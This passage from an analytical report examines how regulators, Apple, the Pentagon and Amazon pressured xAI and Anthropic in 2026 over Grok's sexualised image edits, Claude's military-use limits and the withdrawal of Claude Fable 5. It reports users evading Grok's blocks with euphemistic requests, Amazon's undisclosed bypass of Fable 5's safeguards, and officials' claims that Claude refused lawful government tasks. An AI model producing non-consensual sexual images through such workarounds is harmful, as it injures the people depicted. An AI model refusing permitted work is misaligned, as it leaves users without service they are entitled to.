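- The Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to paying subscribers too, as DW reported.
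- Only subscribers could create or edit any image through the account.
- Wherever the law forbids it, X would block users from creating images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire", according to Channels TV (2026). This kind of restriction by location is called a geoblock.

A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website were still producing sexual content in private. Apple insisted on further changes to the app, which xAI made before the end of January. By 19 March, xAI had restricted the image tool on the app and website to paying users.

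The company never said which pressure it was responding to. In early January an X spokesperson put the responsibility on users and warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. On 14 January he wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero". His statement did not address pictures of children in bikinis. In its announcement that day, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. News reports also quoted Grok's replies about lapses in its safeguards, but a chatbot's output is poor evidence of its developer's reasons.

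*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) suggests that the company had given the risk little weight. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents obtained by *The Washington Post*, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

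### The pressure from governments

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. X answered in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The order came the week before Ofcom opened its investigation, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

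US senators Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey had no direct power over xAI, so they wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores. They wanted a written answer by 23 January, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The table compares the dates of these and other steps with xAI's two announcements.

| Pressure | Date in January | Before the paywall? | Before the block on editing real people? |
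|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom demands an explanation | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission orders X to keep documents | Week of 5 | Probably | Yes |
| US senators publish their letter to Apple and Google | 9 | No | Yes |
| Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 | No | Yes |
| Malaysia blocks Grok | 11 | No | Yes |
| Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 12 | No | Yes |
| California's attorney general opens an investigation | 14 | No | Yes, the same day |
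| The Philippines blocks Grok | 16 | No | No |
| European Commission announces an investigation | 26 | No | No |
| Apple threatens to remove the Grok app | Day not public | Unknown | Unknown |

Advertisers and payment firms were another possible source of pressure on X. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order them to withdraw their services from a platform. In October, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law, so it had not yet sought such an order. Neither X's announcements nor Apple's reported account of events mentions such firms applying pressure on their own initiative.

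### What Apple and Google could do, and what they did

Both stores' rules plainly cover what Grok was doing. Apple forbids content that is "offensive" or "just plain creepy". Google requires apps to stop users from creating or distributing content that facilitates exploitation or abuse, according to a passage that the senators quoted and CyberScoop reproduced. A store can enforce such rules by rejecting an update, demanding changes or removing the app.

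In most countries the App Store is the only ordinary way to get an app onto an iPhone. Removing Grok from it would have cut xAI off from new iPhone users and kept it from updating the app for existing ones. Android users can install apps from other sources, so removal by Google would have restricted access less. Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025, but those who used it on the web or inside X would have lost little. Losing the X app as well would have hurt Musk's business far more.

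Apple and Google had their own reasons to act. In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, the senators argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, "in public and in court", that their app stores are safer than direct downloads. The senators also noted that both companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration raids when the Department of Homeland Security wanted them taken down. On 14 January, 28 organisations made a similar appeal to Google's chief executive in UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026).

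Neither Apple nor Google took any public action. On 22 January both apps were still in both stores, and neither company had answered Engadget's repeated questions.

Apple had in fact been acting in private. It described its dealings with xAI in a letter to the three senators, which The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* dates to 30 January. NBC News obtained the letter and reported on it in April, and 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes from it at some length. The sequence was as follows:

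1. After receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, Apple found X and Grok in breach of its rules and told their developers to produce a plan for better moderation.
2. xAI submitted an update to the Grok app. Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".
3. xAI submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations", but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
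4. xAI made further changes, and Apple approved the Grok app as "substantially improved".

Apple had a reason to sound strict, because it was writing to politicians who had accused it of doing nothing. But xAI could have contradicted Apple's claim about rejected updates if it were false, and xAI's reply to NBC News, as quoted by The Next Web, only restated that xAI prohibits such images. Google is not publicly known to have warned xAI.

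Apple could easily do without Grok, while xAI needed the App Store. Frooman's model predicts that a company in Apple's position will withhold the resource the other depends on, in this case access to the store. Apple instead set conditions and kept the app on sale while it bargained. Rejecting an update does not remove the version already in the store. Apple's approval also guaranteed little about the app's later behavior, because Grok's images come from xAI's servers and xAI can change what the app produces without sending Apple anything to review.

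### What the order of events rules out

News outlets were reporting the paywall before dawn in Washington on 9 January. Reuters' *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026) appeared later that day, so the senators' letter can't have caused the paywall unless xAI knew about the letter in advance. The national blocks and the formal investigations by Ofcom and California also came after the paywall, but xAI may have expected some of them. British ministers were already talking about a ban on X.

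The remaining possible causes of the paywall are the public outcry, Ofcom's first demand, probably the Commission's order, and perhaps an early approach from Apple. The timing fits the others about as well as it fits Ofcom's demand, even though the paywall became known on the day of Ofcom's deadline. The motive may also have been commercial, since making millions of free images is expensive, and a paywall cuts that cost and sells subscriptions.

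Cost can't explain the block of 14 January, because it took a function away from paying users. The block also doesn't look like a fix xAI would have made anyway. Users had been asking Grok for such pictures since May 2025, and the company acted only once several governments were threatening it. California's investigation may have affected when X announced the measures, but it probably had little effect on their content, since xAI is unlikely to have designed a block and a geoblock within hours.

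xAI applied the geoblock only where such images are illegal, which suggests that it was worried about regulators and courts, since Apple's rules don't depend on local law. Pressure from Apple better explains other changes. After 14 January, Grok's account on X blocked edits of real people but the Grok app did not, which matches Apple's conclusion that X had fixed its problems and Grok had not. Apple therefore probably issued its threat after 14 January, and the threat is the best explanation for the later changes to the app. 9to5Mac and The Next Web suggest that Apple's demands also help explain the earlier restrictions, but the published extracts from the letter give no dates that would support this.

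Governments were still pressing xAI about the same images at the time. The Philippines lifted its block on Grok on 21 January after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February.

More than one of the pressures on xAI seems to have been enough on its own to produce the decision of 14 January. If Malaysia had not blocked Grok, xAI would still have faced Indonesia, Ofcom and the Commission. If Ofcom had waited a month, the blocks in Asia and the threat of a British ban would have remained. xAI seems much less likely to have acted as it did if it had faced none of these pressures.

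### Whether the restrictions worked

According to Conger and colleagues, the paywall greatly reduced the number of images. They found that after the second round of measures, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still edited images to show women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. TechSpot cited reports that the block was easy to get around.

The restrictions made the abuse rarer and less public but did not end it. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. In April, after Apple had approved the app, NBC News documented dozens of new cases from the previous month. This was far fewer than in January, but some users had learned to ask for towels, sports bras or skintight costumes. In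 June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

### Where the investigations stand

By October 2026, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was considering whether X had failed in its duties, but it had still not reached even a provisional decision. During the investigation, it found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X changed its service. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, also stopped UK users of the separate Grok service from viewing, making or sharing pornography, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

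The European Commission had not decided its investigation by 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether the EU's existing law works. An EU ban on AI "nudifier" tools took effect that week. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reported that the Commission also asked the App Store and Google Play how they protect users from such tools. These requests can lead to formal investigations and fines, so the stores now have a legal reason to openly take the kind of action Apple took in private.

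Canada's privacy commissioner has completed its investigation and concluded in June that Grok had broken the country's privacy law. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX on 23 November under their consumer protection laws, according to Chen (2026), in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. Reuters described these as the first such suits by US states, so California had apparently not sued in the ten months since it opened its investigation. The two states claim that Musk's companies deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users, but no court has ruled on that claim. X replied with a long statement about protecting children. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, found its tone much more serious than Musk's jokes in January.

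### Case record

- **Decision:** xAI limited image editing by Grok's account on X to paying users on 8 or 9 January 2026. On 14 January it stopped the account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and by 30 January it had tightened the Grok app.
- **What the actors wanted:** Regulators and governments wanted xAI to stop producing illegal images. Apple wanted both apps to follow its rules, and had its store's reputation to protect.
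- **Lever:** Fines and national blocks for the governments, and access to iPhones for Apple.
- **Direction:** Harm became less likely, though users could still get round the restrictions.
- **Likely outcome without them:** Without any outside pressure, Grok would probably have gone on editing real people into revealing clothing, perhaps for subscribers only. Without any single government, the block of 14 January would probably have been much the same. Without Apple, the app would probably have stayed looser for longer.
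- **Strength of evidence:** Strong that the pressures together produced the block of 14 January. Moderate that they produced the paywall, which also had a commercial motive. Moderate that Apple changed the Grok app, because the account is Apple's own and governments were pressing at the same time. Weak that Apple caused either of the earlier restrictions.

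## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude

In January 2026, while regulators were pressing xAI to restrict Grok, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was pressing Anthropic to lift restrictions on its model Claude. The Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, asked for looser terms and bought elsewhere when Anthropic refused, as any customer can. It then used legal powers that no private customer has.

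American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. The dispute that followed led to two lawsuits, which made many of the related emails and memoranda public. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

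### Two limits and a demand for all lawful uses

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguards were much more limited. Its monitoring recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

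The usage policy for the department was also looser than the commercial one, but it always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that kill without a person making the decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through software or see how the department used Claude.

In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's later court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises. Anthropic gave way on almost everything except the two limits:

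| Use of Claude | Anthropic's policy for the department, January 2026 | What Anthropic offered | What the department demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Uses under the policy's other restrictions | Forbidden | Mostly allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |
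| Lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. Anthropic did not believe that Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could have grave consequences. This objection was to current models and might not apply to a more reliable one.

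Amodei's argument about surveillance would still apply as models improved. He wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law protects people much less than it appears to. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic added that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

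Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, thought that the law should set the limits on what the armed forces do, and that a supplier with stricter rules of its own would hold a veto over military operations. On 9 January he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Michael had practical worries as well. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of fighting, and that the model could contain hidden biases. The department also relied on three incidents:

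- Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits.
- An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to this use.
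- In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem.

Outside the government, Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argued that the armed forces cannot base their plans on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

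Both sides therefore agreed that the department could buy from someone else, but disagreed about whether a company could keep supplying it while setting conditions stricter than the law.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

Amodei and Michael respectfully exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. The public argument was harsher. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on democracies' use of AI, and he discussed the subject with *The New York Times* on 12 February. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

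The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from working with the company.

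He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is essential.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X a little over an hour later, adding that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

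The Office of Personnel Management complied that day by blocking Claude, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using it within a week. On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws, passed in 2010 and 2018. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day, and the companies it dealt with were already asking what they were still allowed to do.

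The four measures had very different reach:

| Measure | What it forbade | Whom it bound | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All use of Anthropic's technology | Every federal agency | Judge Lin ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's announcement | Any commercial activity with Anthropic, military or not | Every company doing business with the military | Judge Lin ruled against it in August |
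| Designation under the 2010 law | Supplying Anthropic's products for national security systems | Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor | Judge Lin ruled against it in August |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Using Anthropic's products in the department's systems and contract work | The department and its contractors | In force |

The measure still in force is much narrower than what Trump and Hegseth announced. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) pointed out that it does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Contractors may also keep using Claude in business outside their Pentagon contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advised contractors that they need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The department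 had already asked some contractors to certify that they were not using any Anthropic products.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court while the case continued, and on 27 August she decided almost all of the case in Anthropic's favour.

Lin's first ground was free speech. The government may not punish someone for protected speech, and she concluded from Trump's and Hegseth's own words that Anthropic's public criticism had been a substantial reason for their actions. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and had acted the day after Amodei's public statement. In his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael stated that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

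The department replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin was not persuaded. She noted that the two limits had applied throughout the department's dealings with Anthropic, during which it had given the company a top-secret clearance. She also noted that the government was discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The government would be unlikely to do so if it really feared sabotage.

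Her second ground was that the process was unfair, because Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted on them. It could easily have corrected the main one, Michael's written claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Once the department installs a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before use. The government's lawyers dropped Michael's claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

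Lin also held that Hegseth had misused the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as covering secret attacks, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. The law also required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss this. The government conceded that no law permitted his ban on all trade between Anthropic and military contractors.

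The government won on a few points. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favour of agencies that had done nothing to carry out his order. She also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

### The appeals court's ruling

Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to a different court, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April its judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the supply of military AI during a war, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported.

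On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out their reasoning in detail.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so that it fails to work. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's motives do not matter under the law.

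Anthropic answered that it could not access a model the department was already using. The majority did not think this settled the matter, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic would train its preferences into each of them. Katsas said an overly restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users' tasks more than once (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

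The majority rejected the other objections too. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It held that the lack of advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic had argued its case to the department afterwards and lost. On free speech, it found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

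Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the law as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic, however, had been honest about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

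The majority's concern about new versions is reasonable, because testing can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual situations, which are common in war. But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government had admitted in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models. The majority's reading therefore applies to any company whose model may refuse a lawful order, which is a practical version of Henderson's objection.

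The courts do not contradict each other on the two laws, and the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one, but they disagree about motive. The ultimatum supports the majority's view of what started the confrontation, because Hegseth named the contract term and set a date. It does not explain why he and Trump went so far beyond cancelling a contract. Lin's view that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic is a much better explanation for that.

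### No settlement by late November

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

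Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast, though they show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings.

The two sides had not settled by then. On 20 November Michael told the broadcaster CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that the company's terms forbade using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons, and that the department's suppliers include weapons developers. Neither ban was one of the two limits Anthropic defended in February. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial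 terms, or he may have been exaggerating.

### Why Anthropic could refuse

The contract itself gave the department little leverage. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that government agencies provide less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

Hegseth's order to military contractors was a much bigger threat, because many of those companies also buy Claude for other work. Frooman's model predicts that an outsider in the department's position will work through allies, but Hegseth tried to force the contractors into that role.

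Anthropic's executives told the court that, if all the measures stood, they forecast losing 50 to 100 percent of revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and a fall of "multiple billions of dollars" in total revenue for 2026. By September the company was claiming that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, Reuters reported. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is Anthropic's own estimate and that no court has awarded the sum.

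Anthropic was more careful in the prospectus, where misleading investors can bring legal liability. It wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses" from Trump's order and the designation, which it listed alongside the export restrictions of June 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

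The documented damage is smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company. Anthropic reported these facts in sworn statements, and the government did not dispute them.

The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Investors do not seem to have been very worried. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day of trading, 19 November, though that does not show what they would have been worth without the dispute.

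Anthropic did not change either limit. The department got it to offer to drop most of its other restrictions, but the number of concessions overstates the department's success. The department wanted the last two enough to break off relations over them, and because the talks failed, the offer never became a contract.

The injunction ended Hegseth's ban on Anthropic's trade with contractors after four weeks, from 27 February to 26 March. Anthropic held out for that long, when it also had good reason to expect help from a court. Nobody knows whether it would have held out for a year while its largest customers left.

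The department's dependence on Claude also weakened its bargaining position. The department used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. In April, news reports submitted to the court said the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was a separate matter because it was good at finding and fixing security flaws. By November he was saying that the department did not use Claude for "war activities".

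### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth's January memorandum covered every AI contract, so the department was supposed to get the same clause from OpenAI, Google and any other supplier. But a clause allowing all lawful uses does not rule out further protections, and OpenAI appears to have had some.

OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei wrote to his staff about it that day, and the news site The Information later published his memorandum. He referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his company's place, so his verdict is worth little as evidence. His description is more useful, because it suggests that the companies chose different kinds of protection:

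| | Anthropic's two limits | The safety layer attributed to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Form** | A promise by the department in the contract | Presumably a technical check on what the model will do |
| **What it would cover** | Every instance of the two uses | Whatever the check can recognise |
| **Main weakness** | Anthropic cannot see whether the department keeps its promise | A lawful use that the check misses goes ahead |

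Anthropic's limits rely on trusting the customer, while a technical check can work without that trust. But Anthropic's limits forbid a use outright, so an official who went ahead would be breaking a contract. A developer could insist on both, which would be a stronger position than either alone, though the department would presumably have resisted it.

Little evidence shows that the department made any rival loosen its terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. If that is true, he had nothing to press them about. But he said this during a negotiation, when it helped him if Anthropic believed that no other supplier objected.

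What happened to Anthropic may have the larger effect on rivals. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A group of 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that it could discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. A developer that saw this has an obvious reason not to ask the Pentagon for limits. This would be anticipatory influence, which seldom leaves evidence.

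### Who took Anthropic's side

Many groups supported Anthropic in court, some for commercial reasons. Industry trade associations were defending their members' businesses as much as Anthropic's limits when they filed a brief for the company in the appeals court in April (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). They had earlier told Lin's court that the measures had led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen". Their members had to remove Claude from products they sold to the government, sometimes without knowing whether this also applied to work done with Claude's help.

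Other supporters had no obvious commercial stake. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that they thought Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI and was consistent with Catholic teaching.

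This support probably helped Anthropic to keep going, but it can't have caused the refusal of 26 February, because all of it came later. The filed briefs are strong evidence that contractors' associations backed Anthropic, but they give little reason to think that this affected its limits on the use of Claude.

It is less clear what investors wanted. Anthropic told the court that investors had raised concerns similar to those of its customers, but they may have wanted the company to compromise or only to know how much money was at risk. The evidence that they pushed for a compromise is therefore weak, and if they did, Anthropic did not take their advice on the two limits.

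### Case records

**Anthropic's limits on military use**

- **Decision:** In the talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic offered to drop most of its restrictions on the department's use of Claude. On 26 February 2026 it refused to drop the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.
- **What the actor wanted:** The department wanted to use Claude for anything lawful. Judge Lin found that it also wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and the appeals court found that the contract term was the reason.
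- **Lever:** A contract worth up to $200 million, then exclusion from government work and a ban on trade with military contractors.
- **Direction:** No clear effect on safety. The offer to loosen the terms would have made some harmful uses more likely, but it never took effect. The two limits survived, though the department can turn to other companies' models for the same purposes.
- **Likely outcome without it:** Anthropic would have kept more of its restrictions in the talks and gone on supplying the department under its existing policy.
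- **Strength of evidence:** Strong that the department's demand produced the offer, since both sides accept the sequence. Strong that its threats did not change the two limits.

**OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon**

- **Decision:** OpenAI announced on 27 February 2026 that it would provide AI to the department, reportedly with a safety layer.
- **What the actor wanted:** A replacement for Claude, on terms that allow all lawful uses.
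- **Lever:** The contract, and the example it had just made of Anthropic.
- **Direction:** Possibly towards greater risk, if OpenAI would otherwise have insisted on contractual bans like Anthropic's.
- **Likely outcome without it:** OpenAI would probably still have sold to the department. It might have asked for stricter terms.
- **Strength of evidence:** Weak. It rests on the timing, a general instruction about contracts, and remarks by Hegseth and Amodei, who both had a stake in how the deal looked.

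## Amazon and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had sold to the public. Fable 5 had been available for three days. The day before the withdrawal, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had warned the administration about a gap in the model's safeguards. Amazon never publicly asked for a withdrawal, so its warning may have had an effect it didn't intend.

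### What Amazon had at stake

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Like Microsoft with OpenAI, it also supplies Anthropic with cloud computing and resells its models, though Anthropic sells Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well. In April 2026 Amazon became a launch partner in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

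Most of these roles gave Amazon a reason to want Fable 5 on sale. A shutdown would take a product out of its catalogue and might reduce the value of its stake. But Amazon also runs computer systems for many companies and public bodies, and these customers would suffer if a widely available model made break-ins easier. As a Glasswing partner, Amazon had also known since April what a Mythos model could do.

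### Project Glasswing and its growing membership

Mythos can find unknown flaws in software, including code that human experts have examined for decades. It can also combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for a general release in April and instead offered it through Glasswing to organisations that would use it to repair their own software before attackers found the same flaws.

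The programme began with 12 partners, all of them American technology or financial firms whose systems support critical infrastructure. Anthropic then consulted US security agencies and added about 40 American software companies. Foreign governments and businesses also wanted to protect their systems, so a few weeks before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it.

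Anthropic later told officials that about 50 more organisations had access. SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* cites White House officials who told *The Washington Post* that the company did not name the organisations for several days, and that the administration then began to consider export controls. Financial News (2026) gave the same account, but both reports rely on the same *Post* article and so count as one source.

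One of the new members was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other news reports pointed to SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic weeks earlier to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had quickly done so.

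The extra members made the list almost 50% longer than the one the administration had approved. Anthropic may have had no legal duty to ask for approval, but after asking once, it should have expected officials to object when it added members without approval. The dispute made the security agencies trust Anthropic less just before it released a Mythos-class model to everyone.

### From the launch to the return

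On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking tasks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. SBS Star's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* reports an Anthropic official's claim that the government had approved the release.

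The main events after that were:

- Thursday 11 June: Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon had told Anthropic. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, brought it up during a call with White House officials that the two sides had scheduled for another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day.
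- Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. in Washington: The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.
- Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide.
- Sunday 14 June: Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington for talks, which ended by Tuesday without an agreement.
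- Friday 26 June: The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- Tuesday 30 June: The government lifted the controls.
- Wednesday 1 July: Fable 5 returned for users around the world.

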